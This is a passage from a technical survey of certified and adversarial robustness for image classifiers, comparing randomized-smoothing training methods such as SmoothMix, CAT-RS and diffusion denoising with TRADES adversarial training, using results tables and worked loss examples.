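- which formula for the radius the researchers used, the one with a single probability or the one with two;
- certified accuracy at several radii, including 0, for each noise level, along with the distribution of p_A;
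- accuracy for each class, or at least for the worst one;
- the ℓ∞ equivalent of the radius, if the paper compares its results with adversarial training;
- for methods that vary σ or discard votes, a proof that the guarantee still holds.

The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them, and *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a simple classifier that receives false certificates as a result. It also provides a corrected procedure. Khilji and colleagues set a good example when they re-certified another group's released network. They identified the exact code version and trained weights, fixed the random seed, and stated that an image counts at a given radius only if its own certified radius is strictly larger. They also disclosed that they used conventional numerical routines, so readers know that the results do not account for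 rounding errors.

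## Later ways to make a classifier stable under noise

The consistency penalty raises p_A by training a network to give matching predictions on noisy copies of an image. Later methods are designed to give the same stability by changing the training loss in other ways, removing the noise before classification, or adapting the noise to each image. The certificate still comes from a vote over noisy copies, so certified accuracies at the same radius can be compared if the networks, test images and numbers of votes are similar.

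### SmoothMix

In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) attacked a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier (σ = 0.5) with increasingly large perturbations. On clean images, the correct class received 66.4% of the votes on average. On images perturbed by up to an ℓ2 norm of 5, the strongest wrong class received 82.0%, so the classifier was more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers.

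Confident mistakes at points near the original image limit its certified radius. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within a point's certified radius, so the certified regions around two points with different answers cannot overlap. If a point at distance 2 from the original image has a different answer and a certified radius of 1.5, the original image's certified radius can be at most 0.5.

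SmoothMix lowers the confidence at such points. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, a training step works as follows.

1. Make two noisy copies of the image x, and take four gradient steps of length 1 that lower the correct class's average probability over the copies. There is no perturbation budget, so the result x̃ can lie up to 4 away from x.
2. Draw a number λ at random between 0 and 1/2, and mix the two images: (1 − λ)x + λx̃.
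3. Mix the targets in the same proportion. The target is (1 − λ) times the average prediction on x, plus λ times the uniform distribution over the classes.
4. Train on noisy copies of the mixed image with this target, alongside the Gaussian training loss.

If the average prediction gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and λ is 0.4, the target for "cat" with ten classes is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Limiting λ to 1/2 keeps the mixed image closer to x than to x̃, which may look like a real example of another class. An optional variant replaces x with the image after the first attack step and keeps the label of x, which adds a mild form of SmoothAdv without a second attack.

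### CAT-RS

*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) introduces CAT-RS, a training method that requires less stability on images that the network often misclassifies under noise.

1. Make four noisy copies and find the share p̂ that the network labels correctly.
2. Draw a number K from the binomial distribution with four trials and success probability p̂.
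3. Train on the K copies with the smallest label losses (at least one) and ignore the others.
4. If K = 4, also use PGD to alter each copy's noise by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1, and penalise the prediction that ends up furthest from a fixed target.

The last step always applies when the network labels all four copies correctly. It applies with probability 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32 when three are correct and 0.06 when two are. The fixed target is the vote shares of a separate network trained with Gaussian noise, so the user has to train that network first.

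The last step is a worst-case version of the consistency penalty. Jeong and Shin compare random noisy copies of every image with the average of those copies. CAT-RS compares the worst copy it finds with the fixed target, mostly on images the network already labels correctly, so it does less to stabilise wrong answers.

The table shows certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, using the same 110-layer network and 100,000 votes per image, and training time on one graphics processor.

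| Training | Hours | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4.6 | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Consistency, two weights, β = 10 | 8.7 | 64.3 | 50.6 | 36.2 | 22.8 | 16.1 |
| Consistency, single weight, β = 20 | 8.7 | 59.0 | 48.7 | 37.8 | 27.0 | 21.0 |
| SmoothMix | 12.5 | 65.0 | 49.2 | 34.5 | 23.5 | 18.1 |
| SmoothMix with first attack step | 12.5 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 37.2 | 25.7 | 19.8 |
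| CAT-RS | 25.3 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 20.6 |

The SmoothMix and CAT-RS papers both use the two-weight version of the consistency penalty as their baseline and report clear gains over it at large radii. Those gains largely disappear when the baseline is Jeong and Shin's single-weight version at β = 20. At radius 1.0 and beyond, the single-weight version certifies slightly more images than SmoothMix, and CAT-RS is within a point of it. CAT-RS is more accurate at small radii, by 3.3 points at radius 0, but takes about three times as long to train.

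The later methods compare more favourably on MNIST at σ = 1.0. With each method's weight set so that accuracy at radius 0 is about 93%, CAT-RS certifies 30.0% of images at radius 2.5 and SmoothMix 29.6%. The consistency penalty certifies 23.4% with two weights and 26.8% with one.

The largest difference appears on CIFAR-100. At σ = 0.5, the consistency penalty lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 36.5% to 24.3%, while CAT-RS kept it at 35.8%. At radius 1.0, Gaussian training certified 10.1% of images, the consistency penalty 13.8% and CAT-RS 17.5%. Jeong and colleagues reused the CIFAR-10 value of β, and a smaller value might have lowered accuracy less. But they also reused the CIFAR-10 settings for SmoothMix and CAT-RS, which evidently transfer better.

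It is less clear that CAT-RS works as its designers intended, by protecting hard images. In one test, they trained a 20-layer network with the worst-case term applied either to every image or only to confident ones, and measured accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Restricting the term to confident images lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 59.7% to 57.7% and raised it at radius 1.75 from 18.5% to 20.6%. Each change is only about 20 images, but both are the opposite of the intended effect. They are consistent with the gradient measurements in the previous section, where easy images dominated CAT-RS training.

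### Removing the noise before classification

Salman, Sun and colleagues introduced denoised smoothing in 2020. It makes an ordinary classifier usable under noise by first passing the noisy image through a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean image. The denoiser D and the classifier f together form the base classifier, whose output on a noisy input x + η is f(D(x + η)). Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any base classifier, so the certificate needs no new proof.

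A denoiser is meant to provide the same stability as the consistency penalty, but it works on the image instead of the prediction. If the denoiser turns every noisy copy of a cat photo into nearly the same image, the classifier will give nearly the same answer each time, and p_A will be close to 1.

A denoiser trained to reproduce the clean pixels can still leave a small error that changes the classifier's answer. Denoised smoothing therefore also includes a "stability loss", which compares the classifier's prediction on the denoised image with its prediction on the clean one. This resembles the stability training of Zheng and colleagues, but it trains the denoiser and leaves the classifier unchanged. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the stability loss gave better results than matching pixels.

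The first denoisers were too weak for denoised smoothing to match Gaussian training. At radius 0.5, denoised smoothing certified 41% of CIFAR-10 images and 33% of ImageNet images, compared with 43% and 49% for Gaussian training. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to estimate the noise in images at many noise levels.

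1. Add Gaussian noise at level σ to the image.
2. Choose the step of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ, and rescale the noisy image to the range the model expects at that step.
3. Run the model once to estimate the noise, and subtract the estimate.
4. Classify the result.

Diffusion models normally remove noise over many small steps, but that would multiply the computation needed for each vote and let errors accumulate. The method's published certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 63.0% on CIFAR-10 and 71.1% on ImageNet. At radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, it was 32.1%, lower than the 37.8% that Jeong and Shin had published for consistency training.

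Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, omit the denoiser and teach a large pretrained classifier to handle noise directly. They freeze its weights and add as few as 81,000 new ones, compared with more than 50 million in a diffusion denoiser, then train only the added weights on images with Gaussian noise.

They report certified accuracies of up to 98.2% on CIFAR-10, but their comparison with earlier methods is invalid. They label the columns of their main table by noise level, but the entries for earlier methods are certified accuracies at the radius with the same numerical value. For example, the four figures for Gaussian training match Cohen and colleagues' results at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.

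### Training against the denoiser's errors

Write the noise as σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and let ε̃ be the diffusion model's estimate of ε. After subtraction, the classifier receives

x + σ(ε − ε̃)

so any error in the estimate reaches the classifier multiplied by σ. On a CIFAR-10 image, ε has a norm of about 55. At σ = 0.5, an error one tenth that size leaves the denoised image about 2.8 away from the clean one, further than any radius the vote could certify. More noise also makes the estimate harder, because more clean images could have produced the same noisy copy. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the distance between clean and denoised images grew steadily with σ.

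Carlini and colleagues had improved their results by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images with their correct labels. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tune the classifier on the denoiser's worst errors. They add random noise to each training image, denoise it and compute the label loss. They then change the noise in the direction that raises this loss, denoise again, and train on the result. One step of changing the noise is usually enough. Each step requires a gradient through the denoiser as well as the classifier, which slows training.

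They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer classifier and 500 images. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier behind the diffusion model | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images only | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
| Fine-tuned on random denoised images | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the worst denoising errors | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

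Fine-tuning alone accounts for most of the improvement at radius 1.0. Choosing bad noise adds another 3.8 points, or 19 images. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 59% to 64%, but the test used only 100 images.

The 46.6% is well above the 38.5% that CAT-RS reached with the same type of classifier but no denoiser. The test sets differ, but with 500 images the sampling error is about two points, so the advantage is probably real.

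Denoising helps only in some settings. On MNIST at radius 0.25, the denoised classifiers certified about 95% of images, compared with 99% for SmoothMix and consistency training. At radius 1.25, the best denoised classifier certified 92.0%, compared with 88.3% for SmoothMix and 87.8% for consistency training.

### Combining a denoiser with a consistency penalty

The stability loss in denoised smoothing is a consistency penalty, but it trains the denoiser, not the classifier. Diffusion denoising dropped this loss because the diffusion model is trained only to predict noise, and retraining it with a different loss would take a lot of compute. Both ways of fine-tuning the classifier use only the label loss, so neither compares the classifier's predictions on two denoised copies of an image.

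Dual Randomized Smoothing, the system from the previous section that chooses σ separately for each image, uses Jeong and Shin's penalty after a diffusion denoiser. The penalty trains the network that selects σ, not the one that predicts the class. The theorem also allows the penalty to be used on the class predictions. This might help, because denoised copies of an image still differ from one another, but the experiments did not test it.

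### Why the noise level cannot simply vary

The proof of the certified radius compares two distributions of noisy copies with the same σ. In high dimensions, even a modest difference in σ leaves almost no overlap between the distributions. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise at σ = 0.5 has a norm of about 27.7 and rarely differs from this by more than 1, while noise at σ = 0.55 has a norm of about 30.5.

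A base classifier could return "cat" only at distances between 26.7 and 28.7 from an image x. With σ = 0.5, "cat" then wins more than 99% of the votes at x, and the formula gives a radius of about 1.3. But if the system uses σ = 0.55 for a neighbouring image, "cat" wins almost no votes there, however close that image is to x. More generally, Jeong and colleagues prove in the SmoothMix paper that, for any fixed difference between the two noise levels, the share of votes that class A is guaranteed to keep is at most a constant divided by the number of pixel values.

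Dual Randomized Smoothing avoids the problem by separately certifying the choice of σ, so the noise level stays constant within the certified radius. Sun and colleagues also checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

### Training a network to choose σ

In Dual Randomized Smoothing, Sun and colleagues train a selector that has to pick a good noise level for each input and make the same choice throughout that input's neighbourhood.

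1. Estimate each training image's certified radius at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, using 100 votes at each level. Discard images that receive no positive radius at any level.
2. Turn the three radii into target probabilities with the softmax function. Radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 give targets of 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, while radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give nearly equal targets, since a wrong choice would then cost little.
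3. Train the selector on denoised noisy images with these targets and the consistency penalty. The penalty is stronger for images that could receive a large radius.
4. Fine-tune the class predictor at the noise levels the selector chooses.

The overall radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, so an unstable selector would limit it even when the class prediction is stable. The consistency penalty made such cases much rarer. It slightly lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at large ones, the same trade-off as in ordinary classifiers. Sun and colleagues write that other training methods would also work, and that they chose this penalty because it was the fastest and still performed competitively.

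The complete Dual Randomized Smoothing system outperforms the closest competing method, Multiscale (Jeong and Shin, 2024), at most radii. Multiscale uses the largest σ at which it can certify the image. At radius 0.5, Dual Randomized Smoothing certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 60.6% of ImageNet images, compared with 39.2% and 55.8% for Multiscale.

On ImageNet, plain diffusion denoising at a single fixed noise level, σ = 0.5, certified more images than Dual Randomized Smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, including 52.4% against 48.0% at radius 1.0. On CIFAR-10 it also certified more images at radii 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25. Choosing σ for each image is useful only to a user who needs some certificates beyond the largest radius the smaller noise level can certify and cannot accept the low overall accuracy of σ = 1.0.

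### Different noise for each pixel

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, vary the noise within an image. Pixels in the centre usually matter more for classification, so less noise there may preserve accuracy. If pixel value i has noise level σᵢ, the certificate covers every perturbation δ with

√( Σᵢ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p_A)

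The proof divides each pixel value by its σᵢ, which makes the noise level the same for every pixel, and applies the ordinary theorem to the rescaled problem. The certified region is an ellipsoid, longer in the directions with more noise. The largest ball inside it has a radius of Φ⁻¹(p_A) times the smallest σᵢ.

Hong and colleagues also report a measure based on the ellipsoid's volume, which uses the geometric mean of the noise levels instead of the smallest. Suppose half the pixel values have σᵢ = 0.25, half have σᵢ = 1.0, and p_A is 0.989. The ℓ2 radius is 0.25 × 2.29 ≈ 0.57, but the volume measure gives 0.5 × 2.29 ≈ 1.15. The smaller number applies to an attacker who changes only the low-noise pixels. They acknowledge that the volume measure is not a formal guarantee, so it should not be compared directly with ordinary certified radii. Their headline result is a relative gain of up to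 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii.

Hong and colleagues offer three ways to set the noise levels. Two of them, a fixed spatial pattern and a pattern learned once for the whole dataset, use the same noise for every image and are sound. In the third, a small network computes the noise levels from each image. In the proof, they avoid a change of noise by computing the levels from the clean image x and keeping them fixed for every perturbed version of x.

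That theorem applies to a classifier that has access to the clean image. A deployed system receives only the perturbed image x + δ, and Hong and colleagues' prediction procedure would compute new noise levels from it. The certificate does not cover this change. It would apply if the system had stored the noise levels for x, or if a second certificate showed that they stay constant, as in Dual Randomized Smoothing. Hong and colleagues think such additions sacrifice performance, but without one the third option does not certify the predictions users receive.

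### Comparing the current methods

Accuracies are percentages, and only rows with the same letter are directly comparable. The last accuracy column is for radius 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on ImageNet.

| Group | Dataset | Method | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 or 1.0 | Training cost | Networks run per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 0.5 | 65.7 | 42.8 | 32.5 | 4.6 hours | Classifier |
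| A | CIFAR-10 | Consistency, β = 10 | 0.5 | 64.3 | 50.6 | 43.2 | 8.7 hours | Classifier |
| A | CIFAR-10 | SmoothMix with first attack step | 0.5 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 43.3 | 12.5 hours | Classifier |
| A | CIFAR-10 | CAT-RS | 0.5 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 44.6 | 25.3 hours | Classifier |
| B | CIFAR-10 | Diffusion denoising | 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | None with pretrained networks | Denoiser and classifier |
| B | CIFAR-10 | Dual Randomized Smoothing | 0.25 to 1.0 | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | Selector and fine-tuning | Denoiser and classifier, plus a separate vote on σ |
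| C | CIFAR-10 | Denoising, random fine-tuning | Best per radius | 72.8 to 79.0 | 57.0 | 48.8 | Fine-tuning | Denoiser and classifier |
| C | CIFAR-10 | Denoising, worst-error fine-tuning | Best per radius | 75.2 | 62.8 | 54.6 | Fine-tuning with attack | Denoiser and classifier |
| D | ImageNet | Gaussian | 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 1 noisy copy per image | Classifier |
| D | ImageNet | Consistency | 1.0 | 41 | 37 | 32 | 2 noisy copies | Classifier |
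| D | ImageNet | CAT-RS | 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 35 | 2 noisy copies and attack | Classifier |
| E | ImageNet | Diffusion denoising | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | None with pretrained networks | Denoiser and classifier |
| E | ImageNet | Dual Randomized Smoothing | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | Selector and fine-tuning | Denoiser and classifier, plus a separate vote on σ |

Groups A and D use 100,000 votes per image. The other groups use 10,000, which slightly lowers their figures. The classifiers also differ greatly in size. Group E uses one with 305 million parameters and a denoiser with 552 million, while group D uses a standard 50-layer network. Much of the gap between D and E may therefore come from larger pretrained networks and the lower noise level rather than from denoising itself.

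The denoiser makes each vote take roughly ten times as long, for everyday predictions as well as for certificates. Sun and colleagues measured 14.1 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for diffusion denoising with 10,000 votes, and 22.6 seconds for Dual Randomized Smoothing. Without a denoiser, Cohen and colleagues needed about 15 seconds for 100,000 votes, on older hardware.

The consistency penalty remains a standard baseline in 2025 papers, including those by Hedayatnia and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues on the ACR. It is a sensible choice when each prediction must use little compute, or when nobody has trained a diffusion model on similar images. For a dataset with many classes, CAT-RS looks like the better choice, based on the CIFAR-100 results, if there is time for its longer training.

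## Training against attacks: TRADES and the weight between accuracy and robustness

Stability under random noise gives no guarantee for a network that classifies an image in a single run, without a vote over noisy copies. Researchers instead train such networks with a consistency penalty between the clean image and an attacked copy. The best-known method of this kind is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Mądry and colleagues had trained only on attacked images, with no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES uses the label loss on the clean image and adds the disagreement between the clean and attacked predictions, multiplied by a weight β.

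### Natural, boundary and robust error

The theory behind TRADES concerns two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The network returns one score f(x), and its answer is the sign of that score, so f(x)y is positive when the answer is right. Three errors describe such a classifier:

- **Natural error** is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong.
- **Robust error** is the share of inputs for which it gets x or some x′ within ε of x wrong.
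- **Boundary error** is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, where the answer changes.

They satisfy

robust error = natural error + boundary error

To see why, take any input x that counts towards the robust error. If the classifier gets x wrong, the attacker can leave it unchanged, and x belongs to the natural error. If the classifier gets x right, it must get some x′ within ε of x wrong, so x lies within ε of the decision boundary and belongs to the boundary error. No input belongs to both errors, and every input in either counts towards the robust error.

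Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy, so its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error was at least 41.5%. Zhai and colleagues later split the certified error in the same way, but used "robust error" for the part that corresponds to boundary error here.

### A distribution that forces a choice

Zhang and colleagues built a simple case in which no classifier can have both a low natural error and a low robust error. The input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The range divides into intervals of length ε, and the correct label alternates from one interval to the next. With ε = 0.1 there are ten intervals, five for each class.

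| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the alternating labels | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers +1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The first classifier is always right on unperturbed inputs, but every point lies within ε of an interval with the other label, so an attacker can always change its prediction. The constant classifier is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its prediction, so it has the lower robust error.

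In this example, the attacker moves the input to a point where the other label is correct. This proves that a trade-off can exist, but not that one is unavoidable when classifying photographs, because a change of 8/255 rarely turns a photograph of a cat into one of a dog. Researchers have proposed other explanations for the trade-off seen in practice, including too little training data.

### Replacing the errors with a loss

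Training cannot minimise these errors directly, because the number of wrong answers has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The usual remedy is to minimise a surrogate loss φ(f(x)y), which varies smoothly and is small when the answer is right by a wide margin.

A surrogate helps only if minimising it leads to the right answers. Suppose 80% of inputs like x belong to class +1, so the best answer is +1. With the logistic loss, φ(a) = log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ), the lowest possible expected loss is 0.72, at a score of about 1.39. If the score must be zero or negative, the lowest is 1. A loss is classification-calibrated if requiring the score to be zero or have the wrong sign raises the lowest possible expected loss whenever the two classes are not equally likely.

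The function ψ gives the minimum excess surrogate loss for a given excess classification error. In the example, answering −1 raises the probability of error from 0.2 to 0.8, an excess of 0.6, and ψ(0.6) = 0.28 for the logistic loss. For the hinge loss, max(1 − a, 0), ψ(θ) = θ, so the excess error is never larger than the excess loss.

Let E* be the lowest natural error that any classifier can reach, L the classifier's average surrogate loss, and L* the lowest possible value of L. Zhang and colleagues prove that

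robust error − E* ≤ ψ⁻¹(L − L*) + average of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ(β · f(x) · f(x′)) ]

Calibration supplies the first term, which bounds the excess natural error. The second term bounds the boundary error in three steps.

1. Count every input within ε of the boundary, whether or not the classifier gets it right. This can only raise the total.
2. An input is that close to the boundary exactly when some allowed x′ receives a different answer, which makes f(x)f(x′) zero or negative. Multiplying by a positive β does not change the sign.
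3. Replace the count with φ, which is at least 1 when its argument is zero or negative and never falls below 0.

Step 1 removes the label from the second term, as Jeong and Shin did with their bound. TRADES therefore stabilises wrong answers as well as right ones. But the second term can also use unlabelled images, and Zhang and colleagues point out that more of them would improve its estimate.

The bound is tight in that, for any amount of excess robust error, there is a distribution, a classifier and a β for which the two sides are arbitrarily close. No smaller bound based on the same quantities can therefore hold for every distribution and classifier. However, the proof uses a classifier that gives the same answer for every input, so its boundary error is zero, and a large β makes the second term almost zero too. The theorem does not show how closely the second term follows the boundary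 error of a trained network.

Zhang and colleagues tested the bound on networks trained to distinguish the digits 1 and 3 in MNIST, with ε = 0.1 and the hinge loss. The bound exceeded the robust error by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, a gap they describe as very small. But the robust error was only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the error.

### The loss for many classes

For K classes, TRADES minimises

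H(y, F(x)) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL(F(x)‖F(x′))

Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for β and describe the penalty as a cross-entropy between the two predictions. Later papers, including *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2022), usually give it as a KL divergence. The choice doesn't affect the attack, because the attack holds the clean prediction fixed. In training, a cross-entropy would also reward confident clean predictions.

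Suppose the network returns (0.8, 0.2) for cat and dog on a clean photograph of a cat, and (0.4, 0.6) on the attacked copy.

- label loss: −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22
- KL divergence: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.33
- total at β = 1: 0.56
- total at β = 6: 2.23

Now suppose a second network returns (0.4, 0.6) on both images. The KL divergence is zero and the label loss is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92, so the total is 0.92 for every β. The first network, which classifies the clean photograph correctly, has the lower loss at β = 1, but the second, which misclassifies both images, has the lower loss at β = 6. The two losses are equal at a β of about 2.1. Ordinary adversarial training computes the loss only on the attacked image, so both networks get a loss of 0.92.

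The proof does not cover the loss used in practice. The theorem applies to two-class problems, and Zhang and colleagues call their extension to more classes a heuristic. They also drop ψ⁻¹ and rely on β to compensate. The bound also requires the true maximum over all allowed perturbations, but training uses PGD, which may miss the worst one. If it does, the second term can be too small to bound the boundary error.

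The KL divergence may also be a poor measure when there are many classes. *THAT* (2021), a paper on adversarial training at scale, argues that large numbers of unlikely classes can dominate the sum. Each class's term is weighted by its clean probability, so one unlikely class adds little, but hundreds together might matter. *THAT* instead compares the network's internal features rather than its class probabilities.

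### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ε = 0.031, just under 8/255, and the following procedure.

1. Take a batch of 128 labelled images and compute the clean prediction F(x) for each.
2. Start the attack at x′ = x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.
3. Compute the gradient of the disagreement between F(x) and F(x′) with respect to the pixel values of x′.
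4. Move every pixel value by 0.007 in the direction that increases the disagreement, and cut back any total change above ε.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the attack has taken ten steps.
6. Compute the full loss on x and x′, and update the weights once.

The attack cannot start at x, because the disagreement has a gradient of zero there, as in virtual adversarial training. The label loss normally has a non-zero gradient at x, so an attack on it can start there. The noise in step 2 is much smaller than one attack step, but it is enough because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient produces a full step of 0.007.

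TRADES closely resembles virtual adversarial training, but it uses a stronger attack, is designed for robustness rather than accuracy with few labels, and has a penalty derived from an error bound. The TRADES paper's experiments do not include virtual adversarial training, so they do not show the effect of each difference.

Adversarial training, including TRADES, is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Using a single attack step would save most of that time, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks falls to almost zero within a few passes through the data while accuracy against the single-step attack rises. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) looked for early signs of this collapse in one-step training on CIFAR-10. It found that the KL divergence used in TRADES reacted only after the gradients at the start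 and end of the attack step had begun to point in different directions. Its remedy is to adjust the size of the attack step during training.

### The effect of β

Zhang and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For CIFAR-10, they used an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) and PGD-20. For MNIST, they used a small convolutional network, ε = 0.1 and 40 attack steps. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

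| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 | 99.4 | 91.1 |
| 0.2 | 89.6 | 37.7 | 99.4 | 92.2 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 | 99.4 | 93.2 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 | 99.3 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| 4 | 82.9 | 50.3 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 | 99.2 | 95.7 |

On CIFAR-10, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy as β rises. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 5. The last step, from 4 to 5, adds 0.4 points of robust accuracy, about the size of the reported variation, and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST, clean accuracy barely changes, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the easier task.

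They conclude that TRADES is not very sensitive to β and recommend values between 1 and 10. That range is wide for a user who cares about clean accuracy, which differs by more than five points between β = 1 and β = 5. At the upper end, Wu and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 gained no further robustness under AutoAttack above β = 9, while its clean accuracy kept falling.

### Results on a larger network

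For their main results, Zhang and colleagues used the same wide residual network as Mądry and colleagues, with 34 layers and ten times the usual width. The table gives its percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under several attacks.

| Attack | β = 1 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 88.64 | 84.92 |
| PGD-20 | 49.14 | 56.61 |
| PGD with 1,000 steps | 48.90 | 56.43 |
| MI-FGSM (PGD with momentum) | 51.26 | 57.95 |
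| DeepFool | 59.10 | 61.38 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 84.03 | 81.24 |
| L-BFGS | 84.41 | 81.58 |

Under the same PGD-20 attack, Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 47.04%, with a clean accuracy of 87.30%. TRADES with β = 1 is slightly better on both measures. With β = 6, its clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, and its robust accuracy is 9.6 points higher.

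Taking 1,000 attack steps instead of 20 lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points, so PGD was already close to full strength at 20 steps. The last two attacks, as run here, barely affect the network. Accuracy under them is higher at β = 1 than at β = 6 because accuracy under a weak attack mostly reflects clean accuracy. A user who relies on a weak attack to choose β can therefore choose the wrong value.

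AutoAttack, which appeared a year after TRADES, is a harder test than PGD alone. Gowal and colleagues trained TRADES networks with later refinements, such as averaging the weights during training. Under AutoAttack, the networks' robust accuracy was between 55.2% and 57.1%, depending on their size, and their clean accuracy was between 84.3% and 85.3%. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) list these figures in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* as the best results for TRADES without extra data.

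Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks that use gradients from another network, as an attacker without access to the target would have to. With perturbations computed on an ordinarily trained network, TRADES with β = 1 reached 87.6% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for their own version of Mądry and colleagues' method. This 3.2-point gap is weak evidence of greater robustness, because the gap in clean accuracy is almost the same (88.6% against 85.5%). The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge was a real test of TRADES against other people's attacks, in which attackers could see only the predicted labels. The TRADES entry came first among about 2,000 submissions. The perturbations needed to fool it had an average ℓ2 norm 11.4% larger than those needed to fool the runner-up.

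### Consistency under random noise alone

The same experiments show that robustness depends heavily on the attack in the inner loop. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with Zheng and colleagues' stability training, which uses Gaussian noise instead of an attack. The network reached 94.64% clean accuracy, far above TRADES, but only 0.15% robust accuracy under PGD-20.

The arithmetic of weighted sums from the first section explains most of this. A network's predictions can be stable under noise and still change when the image is perturbed in one of the few directions an attacker would choose. Li and colleagues did obtain certificates from stability training, but these apply to a vote over noisy copies of the image and cover a small ℓ2 radius. The 0.15% is for an ℓ∞ attack on a network that runs once on each image.

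However, training against an attack does not require a consistency penalty. In the same comparison, a method that applies the label loss to both clean and attacked images had 85.25% accuracy on clean images and 45.89% under PGD-20. TRADES with β = 1 scored more than three points higher on both.

### MART and other changes to the penalty

TRADES gives every image the same β. MART, a method from 2020, multiplies each image's KL penalty by one minus the clean probability of the correct class, and applies the label loss to the attacked image. In the example above, the cat with a clean probability of 0.8 would get a weight of 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.4 would get 0.6. The penalty therefore concentrates on images the network gets wrong or barely gets right. CAT-RS, a smoothing method, instead requires the most stability on images the network already classifies confidently.

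Wu and colleagues group MART with other methods that give some training images less weight. They observe that these methods do well against PGD but tend to do poorly against AutoAttack. If so, part of their gain depends on the attack used for testing, and comparing methods on PGD alone would unfairly favour MART.

Their own approach keeps the weight equal and makes the penalty easier to minimise. They prove for two classes that TRADES at β = 1 never has a higher loss than ordinary adversarial training on the same attacked image. In the example, the losses are 0.56 and 0.92. They attribute part of the success of TRADES to this split, and propose splitting the penalty again:

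KL(F(x)‖F(x*)) + KL(F(x*)‖F(x′))

Here x* is an intermediate point on the attack's path to x′, so finding it requires no extra attack. If the prediction at x* is (0.6, 0.4), the two parts add up to 0.17, about half the original 0.33. Lowering β would also shrink the penalty, so a smaller penalty is not an advantage in itself. But Wu and colleagues report that the split allows a larger β and gives higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

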